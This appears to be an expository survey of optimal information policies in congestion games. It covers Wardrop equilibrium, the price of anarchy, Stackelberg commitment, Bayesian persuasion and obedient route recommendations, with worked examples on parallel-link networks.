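# Optimal information policies for a planner who moves first in congestion games

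## Congestion games, signals and commitment: the concepts

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share roads, cables or other facilities that get slower as more people use them. Each user chooses the quickest option for themselves, and the total delay is usually higher than necessary. Tolls and new roads are the familiar remedies, but information can also reduce delay when someone knows more about the state of the network than its users do.

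If a navigation service knows a road has closed and tells every driver, they may all crowd onto the same detour. If it tells no one, some will drive up to the barrier. It could also warn only some drivers, or use a vaguer warning that sometimes goes out when the road is open. It has to choose among these policies in advance, because its software needs a rule for what to display in each situation, and regular users learn how reliable its warnings are. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022), in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, name TomTom, Waze and Google Maps as services with this kind of information advantage, since they can learn traffic conditions from data and a single driver cannot.

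The planner, whether a road authority or a company, sees the condition of the network and fixes the rule. Some papers call the planner the sender, principal or leader. The planner aims to minimize the total travel time of all drivers. For a company this is an assumption, so Griesbach and colleagues call the service "benevolent".

### Non-atomic games and Wardrop equilibrium

It is easiest to begin with a network whose condition everybody knows. In a non-atomic congestion game the drivers form a continuum, so that each one is a negligible part of the traffic and only the amount of traffic on each road matters. The roads are the edges of a directed graph. Write xₑ for the load on edge e, meaning the amount of traffic that uses it, and cₑ(xₑ) for the cost, usually a travel time, that each driver on the edge then bears. Much of the work on information policies assumes affine costs,

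cₑ(x) = aₑ·x + bₑ, with aₑ and bₑ at least zero.

Here bₑ is the time the edge takes when empty, and aₑ is the extra delay per unit of traffic. Drivers with the same origin and destination form a population, or commodity, of fixed size. Each driver picks a path and incurs the sum of its edges' costs. The social cost is the sum of all drivers' costs, which equals the sum of xₑ·cₑ(xₑ) over the edges. In the general definition, each population chooses among permitted subsets of a set of resources. In a road network, the resources are edges and the permitted subsets are paths.

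A traffic pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium if no driver can switch to a faster route, given everyone else's routes. For drivers who share an origin and a destination, all the paths in use then take the same time, and no unused path is faster.

One can find such a pattern without simulating any driver's search for a better route, because the equilibria are exactly the patterns that minimise a single function, the potential

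Φ(x) = Σₑ ∫₀^xₑ cₑ(t) dt.

This is because moving a tiny amount δ of traffic from path P to path Q changes Φ, to first order, by δ times (the cost of Q minus the cost of P). At a minimum of Φ no such move can lower it, so no path in use costs more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. The converse holds because costs never fall as load rises, so Φ is convex and any traffic pattern that no small move improves is a global minimum.

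In the textbook chapter *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) also uses the potential to show that every non-atomic game with continuous, nondecreasing costs has an equilibrium, and that any two equilibria of the same game give each edge the same cost. If costs strictly increase, the loads are also unique, according to *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015). Standard convex optimisation methods can minimise Φ efficiently, so a planner can compute how traffic will settle. The number of paths in a network can grow exponentially with its size, but Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) note in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that flow problems of this kind can be written with variables for the edges alone.

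With affine costs, the potential is the sum of aₑxₑ²/2 + bₑxₑ, while the social cost is the sum of aₑxₑ² + bₑxₑ. Selfish drivers together minimise the potential, which gives the congestion term aₑxₑ² half the weight it has in the social cost. The potential leaves out the delay that each driver causes to the others.

### Pigou's network and the price of anarchy

The smallest example of the resulting waste is Pigou's network, in which one unit of traffic has to get from s to t by either of two parallel roads. The first road always costs 1, and the second costs x, the share of traffic on it.

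The second road never has a higher cost than the first, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and has a cost of 1. Equivalently, with a share x of drivers on the second road, the potential Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x) falls until x reaches 1. A planner who could assign routes would do better, because the social cost x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1 is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then have a cost of 1 and the other half have a cost of 1/2. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium, but this split doesn't last, since any driver on the first road can halve their cost by switching.

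The equilibrium costs 4/3 as much as the optimum. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest value that this ratio takes anywhere in the class, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that for affine costs it is 4/3, however large or tangled the network. The argument in Roughgarden's chapter becomes quite short for the affine case. Let x be the equilibrium loads and y the optimal ones. At equilibrium everyone is on a cheapest path, so at the travel times that equilibrium produces, no other pattern has a lower total:

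Σₑ cₑ(xₑ)·xₑ ≤ Σₑ cₑ(xₑ)·yₑ.

The right-hand side multiplies the optimal load on each edge by the edge's equilibrium cost per unit of load. This exceeds the edge's true cost at the optimum by aₑ(xₑ − yₑ)yₑ, which is at most aₑxₑ²/4, and so at most a quarter of the edge's contribution to the equilibrium cost. Summing over edges, the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal cost.

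The bound depends on the cost functions being affine. If the second road in Pigou's network has cost x^p instead of x, the equilibrium cost stays at 1 while the optimum approaches 0 as p grows, so the ratio has no upper limit.

Braess's paradox reaches 4/3 in a different way. Two routes lead from s to t, one through v and the other through w. The edges from s to v and from w to t each take time x, where x is the amount of traffic on the edge, and the other two edges each take time 1. A unit of traffic splits evenly between the routes, and every driver's travel time is 3/2. If a link with zero travel time is added from v to w, the route s–v–w–t never takes longer than the old ones, so all the drivers use it. Both congestible edges then carry the full load and every driver's travel time rises to 2, so closing the link would make all of them better off.

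### Atomic games

An atomic congestion game has finitely many players, each of whom adds noticeably to the congestion. Suppose there are n players and each sends one unit of traffic along a single path. A player considering a move to an edge that k others use would face that edge's cost at load k + 1. The game is in equilibrium when no player can lower their own cost by changing path while the others keep theirs.

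A potential still exists, with the sum cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ) replacing the integral on each edge. When one player changes path, that player's cost and the potential change by the same amount. There are finitely many ways to assign players to paths, so some assignment has the lowest potential, and it must be an equilibrium.

Atomic games, however, can have several equilibria with different costs. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives an atomic version of Pigou's network, in which n players choose between a road that costs each of its users x, the number of players on it, and a road that always costs n. It is an equilibrium for all n players to take the first road, with a social cost of n². It is also an equilibrium for exactly one player to take the second road, which lowers the social cost to n² − n + 1. Roughgarden's chapter gives an example with a larger gap, in which four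 players travel on a triangle of two-way roads. In one equilibrium each player takes a direct road, at a total cost of 4, and in another each goes the long way round, at a total cost of 10. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost. It is 5/2 in this example, the largest value possible with affine costs and players of equal size.

### Leaders, followers and commitment

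In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a course of action, and followers observe the commitment and then respond as suits them best. In traffic, the planner leads by committing to a rule about information, and the drivers follow.

Commitment matters because a planner who has just seen that a road is closed may wish to say something other than what the rule prescribes, and drivers who expected that would trust every message less. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which treats such problems in general, assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal anything once the outcome of the signal is known. This assumption is more believable for a traffic app than for a spokesman because the app's messages come from software, though the provider can always rewrite the software.

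Followers are sometimes indifferent between two responses, so the model must specify which one they choose. Under the optimistic convention, also called strong Stackelberg equilibrium, they break ties in the leader's favour. Under the pessimistic, or weak, convention, they break ties against the leader. Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt the optimistic convention, partly because it ensures that a best rule exists. If a follower does what the leader wants as soon as some belief reaches 1/2, the leader would like to bring that belief to exactly 1/2. With pessimistic ties, the belief must exceed 1/2, and the leader can always do slightly better by bringing it closer to 1/2, so no best rule exists.

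*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) examines the convention that ties are broken in the leader's favour, in finite games with one leader, one follower and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Earlier work had shown that the leader's best attainable payoff in such games is almost always the same whether ties are broken for or against the leader, because a slight change of commitment can bring the leader as close as desired to the payoff under favourable tie-breaking. *Pure or Unstable* proves that whenever the best commitment is randomised, then with probability one the follower has another, equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. The theorem doesn't cover a continuum of drivers, where the convention often makes no difference. If every driver has the same information and costs strictly increase, the equilibrium loads are unique, so tie-breaking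 can't affect the planner. The convention does matter in atomic games, which can have several equilibria.

### States, signals and beliefs

The state θ is the uncertain condition of the network, such as "bridge open" or "bridge closed". It takes one of finitely many values and affects the cost functions. Griesbach and colleagues let it change only the constant terms bₑ, while Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, let it change aₑ as well. The prior μ₀, which everybody knows, gives the probability of each state before anyone has any news. The planner's signaling scheme φ sets the probability φ(σ | θ) of sending each signal σ in each state θ.

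1. The planner announces the scheme and is bound by it.
2. The state arises at random, with the probabilities in the prior, and only the planner sees it.
3. The planner sends a signal with the probabilities that the scheme prescribes for that state.
4. The followers work out what the signal implies about the state.
5. They choose their routes, and an equilibrium forms.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. A follower who receives σ arrives at the posterior belief

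μ(θ) = μ₀(θ)·φ(σ | θ) / Σ_θ′ μ₀(θ′)·φ(σ | θ′),

where the denominator is the overall probability of the signal. Suppose the bridge is closed on one day in five. The service always sends a warning when it is closed, and on a quarter of the days when it is open. Warnings then go out on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of all days, and a driver who gets one believes the bridge is closed with probability 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. A driver who gets none knows that it is open. Full revelation is the scheme that always tells everyone the true state; at the other extreme, a scheme that sends the same signal whatever happens leaves the prior as it was.

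Followers with posterior μ care about expected costs, which are still affine because an average of affine functions is affine. The theory of Wardrop equilibrium therefore carries over, with expected costs in place of known ones. The equilibrium cost C(μ) is the expected social cost at equilibrium when all followers hold belief μ, and the planner wants a scheme that minimizes the average of C(μ) over the signals.

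This assumes a public signal, which is the same for every follower, like a message on a board above the motorway. Private signals, such as route advice on a phone, can differ between followers. With private signals, the planner need only consider schemes that recommend a route to each player, because a richer message matters only through the route it leads the player to take.

A recommendation has an effect only if people follow it, and the literature uses two conditions for that. The stricter one is obedience: a player who hears a recommendation does at least as well by taking it as by taking any other route, given what the recommendation implies about the state and about the other players, and provided that they follow theirs. The weaker one applies before the player hears anything. Let a be a list of recommended routes, one per player, and let cₚ(a, θ) be what player p pays when all of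 them comply. Castiglioni and colleagues call a scheme ex ante persuasive if, for every player p and every route q,

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_a φ(a | θ)·[cₚ(q, a₋ₚ, θ) − cₚ(a, θ)] ≥ 0,

where (q, a₋ₚ) means that p takes q and the others comply. On average, then, accepting the advice costs no more than ignoring it and always driving q. Obedience asks for the same inequality separately for each route that the scheme might recommend to p, with the sum over a restricted to the lists that contain that recommendation. Adding up those separate inequalities gives the ex ante condition, which is why it is the weaker of the two.

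A small example shows how ex ante persuasiveness differs from obedience. One of two bridges is closed, each with probability 1/2. A trip takes 20 minutes over the open bridge, 60 if the driver tries the closed one first, and always 50 by a ring road. To relieve the open bridge, an app sends nine drivers in ten over it and the tenth, chosen at random, to the ring road. A driver told to take the ring road has learned nothing about which bridge is open, so she expects 40 minutes by either bridge and would rather disobey. Before receiving any advice, however, she expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 minutes if she follows the app and at least 40 without it. The scheme is therefore ex ante persuasive but not obedient. With only two routes the conditions coincide, because following the advice differs from always taking one route only when the advice is to take the other.

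The ex ante condition suits a driver who decides once whether to use the app and then follows its recommendations. Castiglioni and colleagues justify the condition this way, and add that a reputation for reliability or a contract can hold players to their decision.

### Hard problems and approximate answers

An algorithm for computing a good scheme runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the network, its cost coefficients and the prior. An algorithm that checks every possible list of recommendations does not run in polynomial time, because the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with ten routes each have ten billion possible lists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial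 time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so the problem may still be easy on particular kinds of network.

When a minimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, an algorithm may still find a solution close to the optimum. It has approximation ratio α if the cost of its solution is never more than α times the lowest possible cost. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) achieves the ratio 1 + ε for any ε > 0, and runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε. The exponent may depend on ε, so a running time of n^(1/ε) is allowed, which is n^100 at ε = 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must also be polynomial in 1/ε. With a running time of n²/ε, for example, making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as long. Some authors measure the error as a difference of ε in cost instead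 of a factor. For some problems, even getting within a certain ratio of the optimum is NP-hard.

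## Committing to actions and committing to information, 2006–2011

The first algorithms for optimal commitment were for leaders who commit to an action or to a lottery over actions. A planner who commits to signals instead can reuse much of the same method.

### One linear program for each response

The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm set out the basic algorithm in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). A leader and a follower each have finitely many actions, and the leader knows both players' payoffs. In the game below, the leader chooses a row and the follower a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's, and higher is better.

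| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader more than Bottom in either column. If both players move at the same time, the follower expects Top and chooses Left, and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to Bottom gets 3, because the follower then prefers Right. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between the rows, the follower expects 1/2 from either column. If he breaks the tie in the leader's favour, he chooses Right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

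Conitzer and Sandholm find such commitments with linear programs. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and polynomial-time algorithms can solve it. Let xᵢ be the probability that the leader plays action i, and let u(i, j) and v(i, j) be the leader's and the follower's payoffs when the follower plays j. For one fixed response j, the program is

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ·u(i, j)

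subject to Σᵢ xᵢ·v(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ·v(i, k) for every k, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The inequalities ensure that j is a best response to the lottery x. The leader solves one such program for each response and keeps the best solution. In the example, the program for Left requires Top to have probability at least 1/2, and its best value is 2. The program for Right requires Top to have probability at most 1/2, and its best value is 3.5.

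A single linear program wasn't enough, because the leader's payoff jumps where the follower switches responses. If the coin favours Top even slightly, the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to about 1.5. But the commitments that lead to the same response form a polytope, a region with flat sides, as Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. If the follower has n responses, at most n − 1 inequalities separate each region from the others, and the leader's payoff is linear within each region.

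The method becomes impractical when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs and the leader knows only how likely each type is. The leader must choose one lottery for all the types, which takes a separate program for every combination of their responses. With 3 responses and 20 types there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard, and *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) relies on this result for a traffic system that commits to the probabilities with which different modes of operation take control of vehicles. Bollini and colleagues study the harder case in which the leader doesn't know the types' payoffs and learns through repeated play. If the leader sees only the follower's action after each round, the total loss against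 the best commitment can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. If the leader also sees the type, their algorithm keeps the loss over T rounds to roughly the square root of T.

Finding the best commitment is also hard when there are several followers. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is NP-hard when followers move one after another. When followers move simultaneously and reach an equilibrium in which they may randomise, even with only two of them, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a polynomial factor of the best commitment, unless P = NP.

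### Leaders who commit to actions in traffic

In traffic, the leader may be an authority that controls some of the vehicles. Roughgarden studied this case in *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2001), where the leader routes a share α of the traffic and everyone else then chooses selfishly. In Pigou's network, an authority that controls half the traffic can put all of it on the road that always costs 1. The other half take the congestible road, and the social cost falls from 1 to the optimum of 3/4. If the authority controls a smaller share, the same policy gives a social cost of α + (1 − α)², or about 0.81 when α is a quarter.

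Roughgarden's general rule for parallel links is to compute the optimal traffic pattern and fill its slowest links first. The resulting cost is at most 1/α times the optimum for any nondecreasing cost functions, and at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum for affine ones. Finding the leader's best routing is NP-hard even on parallel links with linear costs, but *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Kumar and Marathe, 2001) gives an FPTAS for parallel links whose cost functions are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients.

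*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) analyses a malicious fleet that uses this power to try to maximise the travel time of human drivers. With two routes, its best commitment is to choose one at random and send the whole fleet down it. The human drivers know the odds but not the outcome, and travel times on both routes fluctuate sharply.

The leader can also be an ordinary user who happens to move first, such as a customer with priority access. Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, study a leader of this kind, who minimises her own cost and doesn't care about the total. Each player uses exactly one resource. If the leader uses resource i with probability σᵢ, and x followers use it, each of them expects to pay

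σᵢ·cᵢ(x + 1) + (1 − σᵢ)·cᵢ(x),

so the leader's lottery affects the followers as a fraction of an extra user would. When all players can use all the resources and costs never fall as load rises, a greedy algorithm finds the best commitment in polynomial time, and the leader gains nothing by randomising. If costs can fall with load, the best fixed choice is still easy to find, but no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a polynomial factor of the best lottery unless P = NP.

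The same barrier appears when players have access to different resources, even if costs rise with load and the leader has only one action. Since she has nothing to decide, the hard part is finding which of the followers' equilibria is best for her. This equilibrium selection problem also arises when a planner sends signals to finitely many drivers.

The easy case also depends on each player using a single resource. In *Leadership in Congestion Games*, Marchesi, Castiglioni and Gatti (2019) allow actions that use two resources and prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, even when all players have the same actions and costs never fall with load. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, and turn each formula into a game. The leader's cost in that game is a tiny ε if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it isn't,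 so even a very rough approximation of the cost would be enough to solve 3SAT. Routes in a road network usually consist of many edges, so a driver who leads would rarely be in the easy case.

### Splitting the prior

Roughgarden's authority needs to control some of the vehicles. The sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model has no such control and can influence the follower only by committing to a signaling scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyze the beliefs that signals produce rather than the signals themselves.

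Every scheme splits the prior into posteriors. In the bridge example, the 40% of days with a warning bring a belief of 1/2 and the other days a belief of 0, so the average is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, which is the prior. Bayes' rule forces this equality for every scheme, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only restriction. If τ(μ) is the probability with which the planner wants to induce belief μ, and the average of the beliefs is the prior μ₀, then the planner can use one signal for each belief and send it in state θ with probability

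φ(μ | θ) = μ(θ)·τ(μ)/μ₀(θ).

So the planner's problem with public signals is to choose beliefs and their probabilities so as to

minimise Σ_μ τ(μ)·C(μ) subject to Σ_μ τ(μ)·μ = μ₀.

With two states, a belief is a single number, so one can solve this problem on a graph of C(μ) against μ. A scheme with two signals corresponds to two points on the curve, and its expected cost is the height, at the prior μ₀, of the straight line joining them. The lowest expected cost the planner can achieve is the value at μ₀ of the lower convex envelope of C, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds C. It looks like a string pulled tight underneath the curve. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender maximises a payoff, so they use the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff curve, which they call the concave closure.

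"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 when her belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The concave closure of this payoff, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it, rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, which is the highest probability of conviction the prosecutor can achieve. He achieves it with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts 60% of defendants, although 70% are innocent.

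If C is concave, every line segment between two points on its curve lies on or below the curve, so the planner should spread beliefs as far apart as possible by revealing all its information. If C is convex, splitting beliefs doesn't help, and the planner should reveal nothing.

The envelope also implies that the planner never needs more public signals than there are states. With k states, beliefs have k − 1 free coordinates, because the probabilities add up to 1. At the prior, some flat surface touches the envelope from below, and an optimal scheme uses only beliefs at which C itself touches that surface. The prior is an average of those beliefs, and by Carathéodory's theorem any average of points in k − 1 dimensions is also an average of at most k of them. Cost is linear on the surface, so using only these k or fewer beliefs gives the same expected cost. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in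 *The Persuasion Duality*, interpret this surface as a price function. In terms of costs, it assigns a price to each state, and the cost at any belief is at least the expected price under that belief. No scheme can therefore have an expected cost below the expected price at the prior, which the optimal scheme attains.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the method works for many receivers if all signals are public, since the common belief determines what everyone does. It generally fails for private signals, because a driver's best route depends on where the others go. Their routes depend on what they have heard, which her own belief about the state doesn't capture.

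### Obedient recommendations as a linear program

For private signals the planner can work with recommendations directly. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, illustrate the approach with a single follower, a depositor who can run from a bank or stay. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Running pays 0. Staying pays −1 if the bank is insolvent and y if it is solvent, where y is between 0 and 1. A regulator, who wants as few runs as possible, recommends running with probability ρ_G when the bank is solvent and ρ_B when it is not. A depositor who hears "stay" obeys if

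(1/2)(1 − ρ_G)·y − (1/2)(1 − ρ_B) ≥ 0.

The regulator's best choice is ρ_G = 0 and ρ_B = 1 − y. With y = 0.9, the regulator recommends a run in only a tenth of the cases in which the bank is insolvent, and a depositor who hears "stay" is indifferent between staying and running. Bergemann and Morris get this answer without constructing a concave envelope.

The same inequalities work for a congestion game with finitely many drivers. With φ(a | θ) and cₚ(a, θ) as in the definition of obedience, and S(a, θ) for the sum of all drivers' costs when everybody complies, the planner solves

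minimise Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_a φ(a | θ)·S(a, θ)

subject to Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_{a: aₚ = r} φ(a | θ)·[cₚ(q, a₋ₚ, θ) − cₚ(a, θ)] ≥ 0 for every driver p and all routes r and q,

where the probabilities in each state are nonnegative and add up to 1. Everything apart from φ is a known number, so this is a linear program. Bergemann and Morris call the distributions that satisfy such constraints Bayes correlated equilibria. They describe every outcome that can arise when players start with some information and an outsider gives them more.

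Conitzer and Sandholm need one program for each response, but here one program covers them all, because a planner who sends signals can provoke different responses on different days and name each signal after the response it provokes. A leader who commits to an action gains nothing from this freedom when there is only one follower, since an average over several responses is never better than the best of them. A planner who commits to information can benefit from it, because the beliefs have to average out to the prior and the planner can't simply settle on the most convenient one. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) combines the two kinds of commitment by having the leader commit to a strategy, to payments that depend on the outcome, and to a signaling scheme.

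In a two-player example, Bergemann and Morris find that public signals are best when each player wants to do what the other does, as in a bank run, and private signals are best when each wants to do the opposite. Drivers want to do the opposite, because a road becomes less attractive as more people take it.

### Two links and two states

Griesbach and colleagues illustrate all of this with a small example. One unit of traffic chooses between two parallel links, and two states are equally likely. In state 1, the cost of link 1 is always 1 and the cost of link 2 equals its load, as in Pigou's network. In state 2, the cost of link 1 equals its load and the cost of link 2 is always 2.

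Let μ be the drivers' belief that the state is 2, and let y be the share of traffic on link 1. The expected costs are

link 1: (1 − μ) + μy

link 2: (1 − μ)(1 − y) + 2μ.

They are equal when y = 2μ, so for beliefs up to 1/2, a share 2μ of the drivers takes link 1 and C(μ) = 1 − μ + 2μ². For higher beliefs everyone takes link 1, and C(μ) = (1 − μ) + μ = 1.

If the planner reveals nothing, the belief stays at 1/2 and the cost is 1. Under full revelation, all drivers take link 2 in state 1 and link 1 in state 2, and the cost is also 1. But the cost curve dips between beliefs 0 and 1/2, so its lower convex envelope is below 1 at the prior.

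The string follows the parabola up to some belief m and then runs straight to the point at μ = 1, where the cost is 1. At m the line has to be tangent to the parabola, whose slope there is 4m − 1. This gives

4m − 1 = (m − 2m²)/(1 − m), or 2m² − 4m + 1 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1/2 is m = 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.293. The best scheme thus has two signals. Signal B tells drivers that the state is certainly 2, and signal A leaves them with belief m. To produce these beliefs, the planner always sends A in state 1, and in state 2 sends A with probability q = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and B otherwise. The expected cost is √2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.914.

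One can check this without the string. If A goes out in state 2 with probability q, the expected cost works out as

1 − q/2 + q²/(1 + q),

which is lowest at q = √2 − 1. Griesbach and colleagues, who use the example to show that full revelation can fail when the state changes more than the constant terms, print 1/4 for this probability. That value costs 0.925, so it also beats full revelation, but it isn't the optimum.

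The tangent line proves that no other public scheme does better. Its height is 1 − (3 − 2√2)(1 − μ). For beliefs up to 1/2, the curve exceeds the line by 2(μ − m)², which is never negative. For higher beliefs, the curve is at 1 and the line is never above it. Dworczak and Kolotilin's prices are the line's heights at the two ends, about 0.828 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, and their average is 0.914.

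With private signals the planner can do better. In state 1 it sends a random half of the drivers to link 1 and the other half to link 2, and in state 2 it sends everyone to link 1. A driver told to take link 2 knows that the state is 1. Link 2 costs her 1/2 and link 1 would cost 1, so she obeys. Drivers are told to take link 1 half the time in state 1 and always in state 2, so a driver who is told this believes in state 2 with probability 2/3. Link 1 costs her 1 in both states, while link 2 would cost 1/2 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, or 1.5 on average, so she obeys as well.

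| Policy | Cost in state 1 | Cost in state 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full revelation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best public scheme | 0.757 | 1.071 | 0.914 |
| Private recommendations | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

Even a planner who assigned routes could not do better than 0.875, because it is optimal to send half the traffic over each link in state 1 and all of it over link 1 in state 2.

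### Would the planner keep to the scheme?

The best public scheme greatly reduces social cost in state 1 but loses some of that saving in state 2. When the planner sends A, about 59% of drivers take link 1 and the rest take link 2. If the state is 2, the social cost is then about 1.17, compared with 1 if the planner had sent B. So whenever the rule calls for A in state 2, a planner who cares about today's drivers would rather tell the truth and send B.

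Drivers who expect this will treat A as proof of state 1 and all take link 2, and the saving disappears. In fact, without commitment, every equilibrium with public messages costs 1. In state 2 the social cost is lowest when as many drivers as possible take link 1, so the planner sends only the messages that put the most traffic there. Any message that puts less traffic on link 1 must therefore come from state 1, and drivers who receive it all take link 2, at a cost of 1. The planner in state 1 would send such a message only if the others were no better, and they are better unless they lead everyone to take link 1, which also costs 1. If all messages lead to the same traffic pattern, it must be the pattern under the prior, with everyone on link 1, and the cost is again 1.

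Commitment to the public scheme is therefore worth about 0.086 here, which is the entire gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same payoffs, so their optimum is an upper bound on what a planner whom drivers don't trust can achieve.

The private scheme needs no such promise. It already produces the lowest possible social cost in each state, so a planner who wants to minimise that cost gains nothing by departing from it. But it depends on the planner having that aim and on drivers not sharing their recommendations. In state 1, a driver sent to link 1 who learns that a friend was sent to link 2 knows the state and will want to switch.

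A leader who commits to actions is also tempted to break the commitment. In the game of rows and columns, once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather play Top for certain than toss the coin as announced. Something outside the model has to hold the leader to the announcement.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where something holds the sender to its information policy. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools commit to coarse grading policies, and researchers have to register clinical trials before they enrol patients. A road authority could publish its disclosure rule and let an auditor inspect the software. A contract with the city might bind a private company to its rule.

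Reputation could also keep the planner to the rule. In the example, suppose that drivers notice any departure at once and never trust the planner again. Telling the truth on a tempting day saves about 0.172 that day but loses an average of 0.086 on every later day. The daily loss is exactly half the gain, so the planner keeps to the rule if it values tomorrow at least two thirds as much as today, which is a modest requirement for a service that people use daily.

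However, a departure is harder to notice than this implies. The rule prescribes B on most days in state 2, so nobody can tell from a single day whether the planner broke it. Drivers could check over many days that state 2 follows signal A about 29% of the time, but they would have to keep records and wait. A planner could make cheating visible at once by tying its random choices to a public lottery draw and publishing the link afterwards.

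The planner could also limit what it learns. Suppose a roadside device observes the state and reports only A or B, with the scheme's probabilities, and the planner passes the report on. After A, the planner assigns probability m to state 2. The curve lies on its envelope at that belief, so no further public information would lower the expected cost, and the planner has no reason to learn more. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the corresponding result for their sender. But a navigation company that collects live traffic data for its other products could hardly avoid learning more.

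In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) emphasise a metaphorical reading of the theory, in which nobody commits to anything and an analyst asks what could happen in a game under many different information structures. On that reading, 0.875 is the lowest cost the two-link network could have, whatever its drivers learn and whoever they learn it from.

### Too many responses to list

The two-link example was easy because drivers can respond in only a few ways. For beliefs strictly between 0 and 1/2 they use both links, from 1/2 on they use only link 1, and C has one simple formula in each range. In a larger network, C can have a different formula for each support, the set of edges on lowest-cost routes.

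Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026) face the same obstacle in *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games*, where a leader sets tolls or capacities. As the leader's choice varies, the set of routes in use changes abruptly, and the social cost has a kink at each change. They construct games in which the number of kinks grows in proportion to the number of routes, which can be enormous. A road with 30 successive sections, each with two parallel lanes, has only 60 edges but more than a billion routes.

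Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph does not help at this scale. They note that one can draw it only for two or three states. Griesbach and colleagues prove that even with two states, the equilibrium can have exponentially many different supports as the belief moves from 0 to 1. If the planner knew which supports mattered, a linear program over them would give the best public scheme.

The obedience program has the same problem. For 50 drivers with two routes each, it has only 100 obedience constraints, but it needs a variable for every list of recommendations, which is more than a quadrillion variables for each state. Conitzer and Sandholm's method takes polynomial time because its input lists the payoffs of every response. A road map with its cost functions is a much shorter input, and the game it describes has far too many responses to list.

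## How much information can save, and why doing better than full revelation is hard, 2015–2021

A planner who cannot list every way drivers might respond in a large network may still want to know how much the best information scheme would save. Researchers first studied this on parallel roads between one origin and one destination. Some compared the best scheme with optimal routing, in which the planner assigns the routes, and others with telling everyone the truth.

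### Private advice on parallel roads

Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim (2015), in *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze*, start with an example of a thousand drivers and two roads. A clear road takes x/1000 hours to travel when x drivers use it. A road with an accident takes an hour, regardless of how many drivers use it. Each road has an accident with probability p, and the drivers know p but not where the accidents are.

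Without an app, drivers have no reason to prefer either road, so about half take each. If an app tells everyone the truth about accidents, then on a day with one accident all thousand drivers crowd onto the clear road, which then also takes an hour. With p = 0.1, the average trip takes 33 minutes without the app and almost 36 minutes with it.

A day with exactly one accident reproduces Pigou's network, where splitting traffic evenly is optimal. Uninformed drivers happen to split this way, and an app could preserve the split by recommending a road to each driver at random.

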